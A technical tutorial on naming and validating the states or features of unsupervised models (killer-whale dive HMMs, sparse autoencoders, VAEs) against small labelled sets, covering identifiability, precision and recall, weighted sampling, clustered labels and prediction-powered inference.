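# Naming and validating learned features with small labelled sets

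## What a label on a learned feature claims

Many models learn from unlabelled data. A researcher supplies recordings, images or text, and training produces internal states or features that divide up the material but have only numbers, not names. Naming one means deciding which property of the world, if any, it corresponds to. One way to decide is to compare it with a labelled set, which is a small number of examples for which somebody has measured the property, called the concept, without help from the model.

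In *Incorporating sparse labels into hidden Markov models using weighted likelihoods*, Sidrow, Heckman and colleagues (2024) studied 2,169 dives by 11 tagged killer whales off British Columbia. They reduced each dive to two numbers, its maximum depth and its duration. For 106 of the dives, they also had video that showed whether the whale was resting, travelling or foraging. Suppose that a model with three hidden states gets only the depths and durations, and sorts the dives into states 1, 2 and 3. State 3 holds most of the long, deep dives, so somebody calls it "foraging".

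That person could mean several things:

- On these 2,169 dives, the state and foraging coincide.
- They will also coincide on new dives, by other whales in other years.
- The state responds to foraging, and not to something that often accompanies foraging, such as depth.
- The model uses the state, so that changing it would change the model's output in the way the name suggests.

Establishing one of these claims does not establish the others, though it is easy to write as if it did. For example, a perfect match on these dives would be weak evidence about new dives by females from the endangered southern population. Only two of the 11 whales came from that population, and both were adult males, which biologists expect to forage more than other whales do.

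Depth is a worse problem. *A multivariate mixed hidden Markov model to analyze blue whale diving behaviour* (2016) reports that blue whales feed on their deepest and longest dives, but also on some short, shallow ones. On other short, shallow dives they are probably just travelling. A state that tracked depth would identify the deep feeding dives but miss the shallow ones. *Nonparametric inference in hidden Markov models using P-splines* (2013) similarly warns that the three states in its model of one whale's vertical speed summarise speeds, and that distinct behaviours can have similar speeds. If every foraging dive in a labelled set is deep, no score on that set can show whether a state tracks foraging or depth.

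The whale model uses its hidden state almost by construction, because it predicts depth and duration from that state. Whether a language model uses a given feature is a separate empirical question, and answering it requires intervening on the feature, not just labelling it. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) amplify a feature or set it to zero, let the language model continue a text, and have a second model rate how often the concept appears. Their faithfulness score is the largest increase over the zeroed condition, divided by the largest possible increase. If 10% of continuations mention the concept with the feature at zero and 55% do at the best setting, the score is 0.45/0.90, or 0.5.

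### Three kinds of model

A hidden Markov model (HMM) describes a sequence of observations $y_1,\dots,y_T$ through a hidden state that switches among $N$ values. McClintock, Langrock and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering ecological state dynamics with hidden Markov models*, list its three ingredients: a row of starting probabilities $\delta$, a matrix $\Gamma$ whose entry $\gamma_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$, and for each state a distribution $f_i$ of the observations it produces. The next state depends only on the current one, and so does the current observation. If $P(y)$ is the diagonal matrix with entries $f_1(y),\dots,f_N(y)$, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, the likelihood of the whole sequence is

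$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T)=\delta\,P(y_1)\,\Gamma P(y_2)\cdots\Gamma P(y_T)\,\mathbf{1}.$$

Fitting usually means choosing $\delta$, $\Gamma$ and the $f_i$ to make this number as large as possible. Standard algorithms then give the probability of each state at each moment. One compares these probabilities with labels.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works on the internals of another model, usually a language model. The language model turns each token of text into a vector $x$ of $D$ numbers, and single numbers in that vector tend to respond to several unrelated concepts. The SAE rewrites $x$ as a longer vector $z$ in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a common training loss,

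$$\lVert \hat{x}-x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1,$$

where the first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises activity. (Another design simply keeps the $K$ largest entries of $z$ and zeroes the others.) Each entry of $z$ is a feature. The hope is that each feature stands for one concept, but nothing in the loss refers to concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as a premise of the method that good reconstruction plus sparsity will yield meaningful directions.

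The variational autoencoder (VAE) starts from a story about where the data came from. Nature draws a few hidden factors $z$ from a simple distribution $p(z)$, often independent standard Gaussians, and then produces the observation $x$, an image for instance, from $p(x\mid z)$. A neural network called the decoder learns $p(x\mid z)$, and an encoder learns $q(z\mid x)$, an estimate of the factors behind a given image. Training maximises

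$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}[\log p(x\mid z)]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The left-hand term rewards faithful reconstruction, and the right-hand term keeps the encoder's estimates close to $p(z)$. The features are the coordinates of the encoder's mean estimate. Researchers call a representation disentangled when a change in one real factor, such as an object's size, changes only one coordinate.

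### Counting right and wrong firings

The usual accuracy measures can all be calculated from one small table. The example here uses invented numbers for 200 dives with video. A dive is "in state 3" if the model gives state 3 a probability above one half.

| | Foraging on video | Not foraging on video | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In state 3 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Not in state 3 | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

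Prevalence is the share of all dives that are foraging dives: 40/200, or 0.20. Precision is the share of the state's firings that are correct, 30/50 = 0.60. Recall, which ecologists and doctors call sensitivity, is the share of true foraging dives on which the state fires, 30/40 = 0.75. Specificity is the share of non-foraging dives on which it stays off, 140/160 = 0.875. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

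$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.60\times 0.75}{0.60+0.75}\approx 0.67.$$

Plain accuracy would be 170/200, or 85%, which sounds good until one notices that a rule that never says "foraging" gets 80%.

Precision depends heavily on prevalence. If recall stays at 0.75 and specificity at 0.875 but only 2% of dives are foraging dives, precision drops from 0.60 to about 0.11, because there are now many more non-foraging dives, which can produce false alarms, for each foraging dive.

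The area under the curve (AUC) uses the probabilities themselves instead of a cut at one half. It is the chance that a randomly chosen foraging dive has a higher probability of state 3 than a randomly chosen non-foraging dive, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. AUC does not depend on prevalence, which makes it convenient for comparing data sets but also tends to make results for rare concepts look better than they are.

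### Why unlabelled data cannot supply the name

Neither a cleverer model nor a lot more data can replace the labelled set for the names themselves. For an HMM, this can be proved by reordering the states. Let $M$ be a matrix that does so, and replace $\delta$ by $\delta M^\top$, $\Gamma$ by $M\Gamma M^\top$ and each $P(y)$ by $MP(y)M^\top$. In the likelihood, every inner product $M^\top M$ is the identity and drops out, and $M^\top\mathbf{1}=\mathbf{1}$, so the value does not change. *Switching Regression Models and Causal Inference* (2018) describes the two-state case, where exchanging all the parameters of one state with all those of the other leaves the distribution of the data the same.

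A model with three states has $3!=6$ equally good orderings of those states, and one with six has $6!=720$. Two runs on the same dives can return the same solution with the state numbers shuffled. A convention can fix the order. *A hidden Markov model for decoding and the analysis of replay* (2014), for example, numbers the states in the order they first appear in the sequence. That helps the algorithm, but a state's order of appearance does not establish what the state represents.

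A modeller can also fix the names of states by deciding in advance which states can follow which. Sidrow and colleagues do this in a second model, which has six states for what happens within a dive. "Capture", for example, is the state that can lead only to "ascent with a fish". Only one of the 720 possible orderings of the six states satisfies all the restrictions. It remains open whether whales catch fish in the moments the model assigns to "capture".

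For HMMs, the distribution of the observations may determine everything except the order of the states. *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (2013) proves that, under the conditions of its theorem, the distribution of just three consecutive observations determines the transition matrix and each state's distribution over observations, up to relabelling the states. The result assumes that an HMM with the specified number of states generated the data.

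Continuous factors are in a worse position. Let $z_1$ be the size of a shape in an image and $z_2$ its brightness, both independent standard Gaussians. Now define

$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

Both have variance 1 and their covariance is zero, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent standard Gaussians. A decoder that receives $u_1$ and $u_2$ can undo the mixing and draw exactly the same images with the same frequencies, so the images give no reason to prefer one description over the other. But neither $u_1$ nor $u_2$ represents size, so the label "size" applies to neither. Any other angle of rotation would also work, so there are infinitely many equivalent descriptions here, compared with six for the three-state HMM.

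Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, turned this into a general impossibility theorem. They assume that there are at least two factors, that the factors are independent and have a density, $p(z)=\prod_i p(z_i)$, and that the learner sees only $x$. Infinitely many one-to-one transformations of $z$ then preserve its distribution while making every new coordinate depend on every old one. The factors need not be Gaussian, because the proof maps each one to a Gaussian, rotates the result, and maps back. Even if a method found the true factors, nothing in the data would distinguish them from a fully mixed set that explains the data equally well. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the result holds even with infinitely many observations.

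The theorem concerns arbitrary models and arbitrary data, and assumptions about either (inductive biases) can break the tie. For instance, if non-Gaussian factors mix linearly, a classical result from 1994 shows that they can be recovered. Sparsity is another such assumption. A sparse code generally stops being sparse when rotated, so an SAE's loss favours some axes over others. Those axes may not be the meaningful ones, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes them only as candidate directions and warns against reading them as the one true set.

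The ambiguity turns up in practice as well as in proofs, despite the biases built into real methods. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six VAE-based methods on seven image data sets. Random seeds and tuning parameters seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the good models without the true factor values. The images were small and mostly synthetic, so the experiment doesn't settle what happens in large language models.

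### What a few labels can settle

Suppose the model has correctly separated the whale's foraging, travelling and resting dives into three states. The only remaining task is to match the three names to the states, which can be done in six ways. One reliable foraging label and one reliable resting label are enough if the model has placed those two dives correctly, since the remaining state must be travelling. In practice one wants more labels because the model may have misplaced any single dive, but the number needed is still small. *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) similarly uses unlabelled data to determine the boundaries between regions and labelled data to learn which class each region belongs to.

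Suppose the states are wrong. State 3 holds 100 dives, of which 60 are foraging and 40 are travelling, because both kinds of dive are long and deep on this stretch of coast. All six orderings keep those 100 dives together. The name "foraging" has a precision of 0.6, and no other name on the list has a higher precision. A thousand more labels would give a more exact estimate of that precision but wouldn't raise it. Naming can merge two states if both turn out to be foraging, but it can't split a state that mixes two behaviours.

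*Statistical modelling of individual animal movement* (2016) says that an HMM picks up the strongest patterns in the data, and that no mechanism makes those patterns biologically meaningful. *An Introduction to Animal Movement Modeling with Hidden Markov Models* (2018) also warns that a good match between states and behaviours does not validate the model. SAEs have a similar problem, called feature absorption. *DECODE* (2026) describes this as a feature that appears to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions, on which some other feature fires instead. Inspecting each feature alone does not reveal the problem.

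Correcting a wrong state requires changing the model, which anchoring does and naming does not. Naming attaches a concept to a state or feature after training. Anchoring uses the labels during training so that a particular state or feature comes to represent the concept. The whale model of Sidrow and colleagues is anchored, because a dive labelled "foraging" can come only from the foraging state and the parameters are fitted under that constraint. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) tried both a supervised term in the VAE's loss and a use closer to naming, in which the labels only select among trained models. They point out that the impossibility theorem no longer applies once the learner observes some values of the factors.

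Even with anchoring, the 2,063 unlabelled dives can outweigh the 106 labelled ones. Mey and Loog (2019), in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, survey the theory of combining the two kinds of data and stress that unlabelled examples can make a classifier worse when the method's assumptions about the data are false. If foraging and travelling dives really have the same depths and durations, labels cannot separate them on those two measurements, and telling them apart requires another sensor.

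What the labels record also matters. In *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation*, Szabó, Hu and colleagues (2017) studied labels that record which factor changed between two images, but not by how much. Given images of two types of car from all angles, an encoder could measure the viewing angle correctly for one type and mirror it for the other. "30 degrees" would then mean opposite things for the two types, but the encoder would still be consistent with every label, and the model's generated images would have the right distribution. Szabó and colleagues prove that these labels cannot rule out such an encoder when at least two angles are equally likely, even with unlimited data, though it often failed to appear in their experiments on synthetic images. A few images of both types labelled with the actual angle would reveal the error.

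### Independent measurements and educated guesses

Labels can test a name only if they could have shown it to be wrong. They must therefore come from independent measurement, which uses evidence other than the state or feature under test, and preferably other than the model's input. Drone video meets that standard for the three dive types because the observers watched the whale, while the model's input is depth and duration. If the observers had labelled dives as foraging because they were deep, a depth-based state would have scored well by construction.

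The evidence used to check a label can be more or less independent of the data the model used. The study of one whale's vertical speed checked its states against the whale's depth, which the model had not used directly. But the speeds are differences between those depths, so the check could show where in a dive each state occurs, not whether the whale was feeding there. The six-state killer whale model has 156 labels. Five mark a prey capture, which Sidrow and colleagues identified from crunching sounds on an underwater microphone and supporting video. This evidence comes from outside the model's data, although they used the depth record to decide which crunches counted. Another 130 labels come from a rule that marks the first two seconds of each dive as "descent". They are useful for anchoring, but predicting all 130 correctly would be poor evidence that the model has learned anything about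 whales.

Names for SAE features usually start without any measurement. There are far too many features to inspect by hand, so, as Peng and colleagues explain, a basic approach is to show a language model some texts on which a feature is high and some on which it is low, and ask what the high ones have in common. The resulting description is often sensible, but it can be inaccurate. Puri and colleagues found a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" whose description was "belt", and another that responded strongly to the word "each" but also to many unrelated words.

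Such a name is a hypothesis, and the table of dives shows why. Top-activating examples come only from the strongest firings in the top row, where the feature fires. They include none of the cases the feature missed, so they carry no information about recall, and they can make precision look much better than it is across weaker firings. They also fit too many names. *DECODE* gives the example of a feature that fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and interprets it as mathematics. It could equally represent the vocabulary of university courses, or textbooks. A shop receipt full of sums and a chapter from a history textbook would help distinguish these possibilities, but neither is likely to be among the top-activating examples.

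## Collecting the labelled examples

Testing a feature's name requires examples that a search through top activations would miss, and a way to measure the concept independently of the model. Either is easy to lose by accident, often through a decision that seems harmless during labelling.

### Choosing the reference measurement

A different instrument, like the drone cameras and underwater microphones in the killer whale study, is usually the safest choice. Leaks tend to happen later, when someone turns a recording into a label. Sidrow and colleagues ignored crunching sounds more than 30 seconds before the whale's ascent, because earlier research had found that killer whales catch prey just before they ascend. They used a threshold of 70% of the dive's maximum depth to decide when the ascent began. But change in depth is also one of the model's inputs, and the model allows a capture to lead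 only to an ascent. A fish caught a minute before the ascent would get no capture label, so these labels can't show whether the model misses such catches.

Expert annotators no longer give an independent opinion once they have seen the model's output, such as a dive plot coloured by the model's states or a text with the feature's activations highlighted. Hiding the output fixes this, but an expert who labels dives from the depth trace is still using the model's input.

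Protein databases mix the results of laboratory assays, such as tests of whether a protein binds zinc, with annotations that software inferred from similar sequences. If a model of protein sequences has a "zinc-binding" feature that agrees with those annotations, the agreement may only show that the model and the software both group similar sequences together. Assays also usually return a number, so somebody has to choose the cut-off above which a protein counts as binding, and they should choose it before looking at the feature.

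The remaining option is to construct inputs that contain the concept. This takes little effort, and it works for concepts that rarely appear in ordinary data. But the instructions can make the test too easy. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) prompts a language model for a sentence that "strongly exhibits" the concept, and *SAEExplainer* (2026) prompts for sentences that unambiguously match a feature's description. Ordinary examples are weaker and messier, so recall on constructed examples will probably be higher than recall on ordinary ones. And if the feature doesn't activate on a text written from its description, the test doesn't show whether the description is wrong or the feature activates on only some instances of the concept.

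Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, generate examples without using the feature's description. They give a language model 15 excerpts on which a feature fires, ask for ten new texts like them, and count how many make the feature fire. Of 1,347 features that an automatic test had scored as highly interpretable, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Annotators checked whether the new texts were bad imitations by comparing 102 texts with the original excerpts, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to make the feature fire as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine excerpts. They also rated every text written for some other feature as unrelated or weakly related, which suggests that they were paying attention.

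This is good evidence that the misses are real, but it covers only texts similar to those the feature already fires on. If a "harmful requests" feature fires only on requests about weapons, the imitations will be about weapons too, and the feature could get a perfect score while missing every request about fraud. Tian and colleagues also had to drop features that fired too rarely or did not fire on shortened excerpts, which left 2,061 of the 10,000 they sampled in their main experiment.

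Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) point out in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that a generation prompt is also an incomplete label. An image generated from the prompt "cat" may well contain a sofa, so somebody has to check it before using it as a negative example for "sofa".

### Which examples to label

Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 of 100,000 items, and the budget allows 300 labels. A simple random sample would include about three firings, too few to estimate precision. It is better to draw one random sample from the firings and another from the silent items:

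| | Items | Labelled | True cases found | Estimated true cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 800 |
| Feature silent | 99,000 | 200 | 1 | 495 |

Precision is about 80%, and recall is

$$\frac{800}{800+495}\approx 0.62.$$

Each labelled firing represents 10 items here, while each labelled silent item represents 495. Counting labels without weighting them would wrongly give a recall of 80/81, or 99%. The general rule is to weight each labelled item by one over its probability of selection, a correction that *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) credits to Horvitz and Thompson (1952).

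The 62% recall estimate depends heavily on one item. A standard 95% interval for one true case in 200 is about 0.013% to 2.75%. That range corresponds to between 13 and 2,700 misses, or a recall between 98% and 23%, even if the count of 800 hits is exactly right.

Finding no true case among the 200 would still leave recall uncertain. If a share $p$ of silent items are true cases, the chance of drawing none in $n$ independent tries is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, because $\ln 0.05\approx -3$. This is called the rule of three. With $n=200$, $p$ could be as high as 1.5%, which means 1,485 misses among the 99,000 silent items and a recall of 800/2,285, or about 35%. To be confident that recall is at least 89%, one would need to label nearly 3,000 silent items and find no true cases.

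Labelling only the top activations leaves the second row of the table empty. The resulting score is the share of labelled firings that fit the description. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng call it recall because they treat the description as a prediction of when the feature fires. If we instead treat the feature as a detector of the concept, the same score is precision, measured only on the strongest firings.

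A popular compromise is to take half the examples from the top activations and half at random. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tested this by randomly adding false positives to a concept's labels until the number of positives doubled, which should lower a sound score. The correlation between activation and concept fell noticeably for 99.9% of units when calculated over all inputs, but for only 60% when calculated on 25 top inputs and 25 random ones. The top inputs made up half the sample but only 0.2% of the data, and the calculation didn't weight the inputs to correct for this.

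Oversampling firings is safe if the examples are then weighted. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, wanted the same correlation for individual neurons of image models, but found that small random samples often contained no example of the concept. They therefore favoured images on which the neuron's activation was high and on which SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, indicated that the concept was present. They added a small constant so that every other image had some chance of selection too. After weighting, they needed about 30 times fewer labels than with uniform sampling for the same error. Their test with real raters covered only five neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard", so the saving could be smaller for vaguer ones. Sampling by squared activation, which requires no guess about whether the concept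 is present, also did much better than uniform sampling.

Active selection picks the items about which a current classifier is least certain, or whose labels would most affect a decision. This can train a classifier well, but the labelled set stops resembling the data. Hughes, Bull and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support*, which deals with monitoring structures such as bridges, where each label requires an inspection. Decisions improved quickly at first, then got worse later as the bias built up. The model affected was a mixture of Gaussians, which is closely related to an HMM. Classifiers that learn only how to separate the classes, and not how each class generates data, were much less affected.

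Weights can correct the bias in an actively selected sample only if every item had some chance of selection. Labelling only the 100 most uncertain items gives all the others a probability of zero, so no weighting can make the sample represent them. Sampling at random from all items, with higher probabilities for uncertain ones, avoids this problem. The probabilities should be recorded because they are needed to calculate the weights.

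### Labels that come in clusters

All the calculations so far assume that labels are independent. Labels from one animal usually aren't, because a whale that is easy to classify on one dive tends to be easy on the next. If each animal contributes $m$ labels and the correlation between labels from the same animal is $\rho$, the variance of an average grows by the design effect,

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

If 100 labels come from five animals, 20 from each, and labels from the same animal have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is $1+19\times 0.5=10.5$. The 100 labels then carry about as much information as 10 independent ones. If 80 of the 100 are correct, the standard error of the estimated precision is 13 percentage points, compared with 4 if the labels were independent.

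More labels from the same five animals hardly help, because the effective sample size never exceeds $5/0.5=10$. Spreading the 100 labels over 20 animals, five from each, lowers the design effect to 3 and raises the effective sample size to about 33. It is therefore usually worth paying more per label to reach a new animal.

The 106 labelled dives in the whale study come from at most 11 whales, so they carry less information than 106 independent dives would. Sidrow and colleagues also split each whale's record in two for cross-validation, so they normally tested the model on one half of a record after training it on the other half. The scores therefore measure how well the model performs on new dives by the same whales better than they measure how well it performs on new whales.

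Text is also clustered, because sentences from one document share a topic and an author, and web data contains many near-copies. Generated texts can resemble one another too. In Tian and colleagues' data, 28% of pairs of texts generated for the same feature shared a run of at least two tokens, compared with 18% of pairs of genuine excerpts. Clustering matters particularly for the rule of three, because if the 200 silent items come from a handful of documents, the real upper limit on misses is higher than 1,485.

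### Wrong labels and vague ones

Label errors do the most damage where true cases are rare. In the recall example, wrongly marking a single silent item as a true case adds 495 nonexistent misses to the estimate. Two more annotators should therefore check every true case found among the silent items, as well as a random sample of the rest, since annotators also overlook true cases.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues measured an error rate of about 13% among workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. Suppose that a concept is present in 1% of images and that each rater errs independently 13% of the time. The odds that the concept is present start at 1 to 99, and each "yes" multiplies them by $0.87/0.13\approx 6.7$. The probability is only 6% after one "yes", 31% after two and 75% after three. These figures don't hold if the raters share a confusion, such as taking salamanders for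 lizards, because they can then all give the same wrong answer.

Bayesian pooling of this kind cut the number of ratings needed by a factor of about five, but only when SigLIP supplied a separate starting probability for each image. With the same starting probability for every image, pooling did about as well as a majority vote. Most of the saving therefore came from SigLIP's estimates, and the result no longer depends on human ratings alone. The best-scoring method for naming neurons had also used SigLIP to choose its names. On one of the two image models, its average correlation was 0.15 when pooling used the uniform starting probability and 0.24 when it used SigLIP's. The method came first either way, so the ranking seems reliable, but the higher score is harder to interpret.

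Disagreement between annotators can also mean that nobody has defined the concept properly. A written definition with a few borderline cases might fix that, but more raters won't. Raw agreement is a bad guide when the concept is rare, because two annotators who each mark 1% of items at random will agree on about 98% of them. A more informative measure is how often the second annotator also marks an item that the first one marked.

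Labels don't always have to be precise. Locatello and colleagues deliberately damaged the few labels they used to choose among trained VAEs. Reducing each factor to at most five values did little harm, and replacing 10% of the labels at random did only slightly more. Labelling only two of the factors did more harm, though the labels remained useful. The researchers advise labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer factors accurately. One of their data sets has 183 types of car, so 100 exact labels would leave many types without an example.

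This advice works for testing whether a coordinate follows size or brightness, because five levels of size are plenty for that. It works less well for closely related concepts. Foraging includes searching, chasing and catching, and if annotators label all three "foraging", no test on those labels can show that a state responds only to chasing. Annotators should record the finest categories they can judge reliably, because they can merge categories later but can't split them without going back to the recordings.

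### Negatives that resemble the concept

A hard negative is an example that lacks the concept but resembles examples that have it. To separate foraging from depth, for instance, the labelled set needs long, deep dives on which the whale travelled without feeding. A random sample may contain few of these. The set also needs short, shallow dives on which the whale did feed.

Tests of feature descriptions have a similar problem, although a "negative" there is a text that does not activate the feature. In the detection test of *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), a language model uses a description to predict whether each text activates the feature. The test includes negatives so that the score can reflect both precision and recall. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) draws ten negative sentences at random for each feature. Suppose a feature activates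 only on cancer but its description is "medicine". Only negatives about other medical topics would expose the mistake. If these make up 2% of all negatives, a random draw of ten will include none of them 82% of the time.

Hand-picked hard negatives have no known probability of selection, so they can't go into the same calculation as a random sample. Adding fifty of them would lower the measured precision of an ordinary state. One can report them separately as a stress test. One can also divide the dives by depth before labelling, draw a random sample from each group, and weight the results. This produces plenty of deep non-foraging dives, if there are any, and keeps the estimates valid.

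### Combining a few labels with many predictions

A language model can now judge thousands of texts for less than the cost of a few expert labels. Treating its judgements as labels would carry its errors into the result, but throwing them away wastes information. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to use them safely. Suppose that $n$ items have both a label $Y_i$ and a prediction $f(X_i)$, and that $N$ further items $\tilde X_i$ have only a prediction. The estimate of the mean label is

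$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i)-Y_i\big).$$

The left-hand term is the average prediction, and the right-hand term subtracts the average error measured on the labelled items. A 95% interval is

$$\hat\theta\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\hat\sigma^2_f}{N}},$$

where $\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the errors and $\hat\sigma^2_f$ that of the predictions. If the errors vary less than the labels do, and $N$ is large, this interval is narrower than one from the labels alone.

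In the recall example, 80 of 100 labelled firings were correct, so the labels alone give a precision of 0.80, give or take 0.08. A language model might accept 83 of the same 100, wrongly accepting four and wrongly rejecting one, which overstates precision by 0.03. If it accepts 84% of the other 900 firings, the corrected estimate is $0.84-0.03=0.81$, give or take 0.05. Matching that narrower interval with labels alone would take about 250 labels.

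The method assumes nothing about how accurate the predictions are. It is valid if the labelled and unlabelled items are independent draws from the same distribution, and if the predictor is independent of both. The first condition means that labels from one coast cannot correct predictions about another. Rewriting the language model's prompt until its predictions agree with the 100 labels breaks the second condition and makes the measured error too small. If the labels must also train the predictor, Zrnic and Candès (2023) offer a variant in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* that removes the resulting bias. The correction treats $Y_i$ as the truth, so it does not fix wrong labels.

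Predictions can also widen the interval. Suppose the same language model marks four of the 200 labelled silent items as true cases, and only one of them is. Its errors then have about three times the variance of the labels, and the interval for the share of misses is about 1.7 times as wide as it would be without the predictions. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by using the data to choose how much weight to give the predictions. With so few true cases, though, none of these normal-theory intervals is very reliable, and an exact interval, like the one given earlier for one case in 200, is safer.

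Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine the idea with active selection. They label each item with a known probability $\pi(X_i)$, which is higher where the predictor is less certain, and divide the observed error by that probability. Over $M$ items, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(f(X_i)+\big(Y_i-f(X_i)\big)\frac{\xi_i}{\pi(X_i)}\right),$$

where $\xi_i$ is 1 if somebody labelled the item and 0 otherwise. They report savings of over 80% of the labels that classical methods would need. The danger lies in confident mistakes. If an item has a 1% chance of selection and the prediction for it is wrong, then whenever it does come up, its error counts a hundredfold.

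In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) found that active selection gave noisier estimates than uniform sampling on survey data about a presidential candidate's approval. They had trained the predictor on a small data set, so its uncertainty scores were poor. To fix this, they mix the two sets of sampling probabilities, leaning towards uniform sampling when the uncertainty scores look unreliable. Models often make confident errors on exactly the unusual cases that a labelled set is meant to include, so some uniform sampling seems worthwhile.

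### What to record about each label

Much of this information is cheap to write down on the day and very hard to reconstruct a year later:

- the item, and the animal, document or recording it came from, with the date
- how the item entered the set, and its probability of selection
- the instrument, annotator, assay or prompt behind the label
- what the annotator could see, including any of the model's inputs or outputs
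- any rule used to turn the measurement into a label, with its cut-offs
- each annotator's original answer, before any pooling, with "can't tell" as a permitted answer
- the finest category the annotator was willing to give, and the version of the definition in force
- whether the label is for choosing names, for training or for testing, decided before anyone compares it with the model

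## Matching features and states to measured concepts

Once some labels are reserved for choosing names, matching is mostly counting. The more candidates there are for each name, the less trustworthy the result. A three-state HMM allows only six assignments of names to states, but an SAE may have thousands of candidate features for a single concept, and if the labelled set is small, some of them will match the labels by chance.

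### Naming the states of an HMM

The fitted model first decodes each whole record, including unlabelled dives, without using the labels. Local decoding picks the most probable state at each moment separately, while the Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable sequence of states for the whole record. The two can disagree because the most probable state at one moment may require an unlikely switch between states. The modeller should choose between the methods before comparing either result with the labels.

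The next step is a table of decoded states against labels. This one uses invented numbers for 100 labelled dives:

| | Resting | Travelling | Foraging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 20 | 22 | 0 | 42 |
| State 2 | 3 | 25 | 2 | 30 |
| State 3 | 1 | 5 | 22 | 28 |
| Total | 24 | 52 | 24 | 100 |

One-to-one assignment gives each state a different name, choosing the ordering of names with the largest total in the matching cells. Naming each state after its most common behaviour would make states 1 and 2 both "travelling" and leave none for resting. Calling states 1, 2 and 3 resting, travelling and foraging, respectively, matches 20 + 25 + 22 = 67 dives, while the next-best ordering matches 47. With many states, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best ordering without trying them all. If the dives had unequal chances of selection, each cell should hold the sum of its dives' weights instead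 of their count.

The best assignment can still give a state a bad name. State 1 includes 20 of the 24 resting dives, but 22 of its 42 dives are travelling dives, so "resting" would be wrong for more than half. The analyst can either call the state "resting or travelling" or change the model.

Decoding also assigns a dive to a single state even when that state's probability is only 51%. One can check whether this affects the best assignment by filling the table with probabilities instead of counts, so that such a dive adds 0.51 to one row and 0.49 to another. If the best assignment changes, the original depended on dives that the model could barely classify.

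### Scoring every feature against every concept

An SAE feature has a numerical activation for each input, while a label is usually a yes or a no. Researchers commonly convert the activation to a yes or no too, calculate F1 for every pair of feature and concept, and give each concept's name to the feature that scores highest for it. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) count a feature as on whenever its activation is above zero.

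Zero is a natural threshold for an SAE that keeps only its $K$ largest activations. Features in other SAEs can activate weakly on many unrelated inputs, and then the choice of threshold matters a lot. Suppose 120 texts contain a concept. A feature is above zero on 400 texts, including 100 of the 120, which gives an F1 of 0.38. It is above half its maximum on 80 texts, 72 of which contain the concept, which gives an F1 of 0.72. The concept is a reasonable name for the feature's strong activations but a poor one for its weak activations, so anyone who uses the name needs to know the threshold.

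Studies of protein models usually search for the best threshold. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, divide each feature's activation by its maximum and try thresholds of 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 for every pair of feature and concept. *ProtSAE* (2025) searches eight values from 0 to 0.8, and *PairSAE* (2026) uses steps of 0.1. When activations are divided by the maximum, one unusually large activation can shift every threshold for that feature. Trying more thresholds also creates more chances to fit the labels by luck. Simon and Zou had 10,240 features and 433 concepts for each layer of the model, so five thresholds meant about 22 million F1 scores. They could risk this many comparisons because they had 25,000 proteins for choosing matches and another 25,000 for checking them.

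Klotz and colleagues deliberately ignore the size of activations. They want a feature to score low if its weak activations mean one concept and its strong activations another, because they regard such a feature as badly separated. A threshold search could give the same feature a high score for the second concept. Neither choice is wrong, but a name from a threshold search may apply only to activations above the threshold.

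A fixed pass mark for F1, such as 0.5, is hard to interpret without knowing how common the concept is. If prevalence is $p$, a feature that fires on everything has precision $p$ and recall 1, so

$$F_1=\frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

That is 0.67 for a concept present in half the examples and 0.02 for one present in 1% of them.

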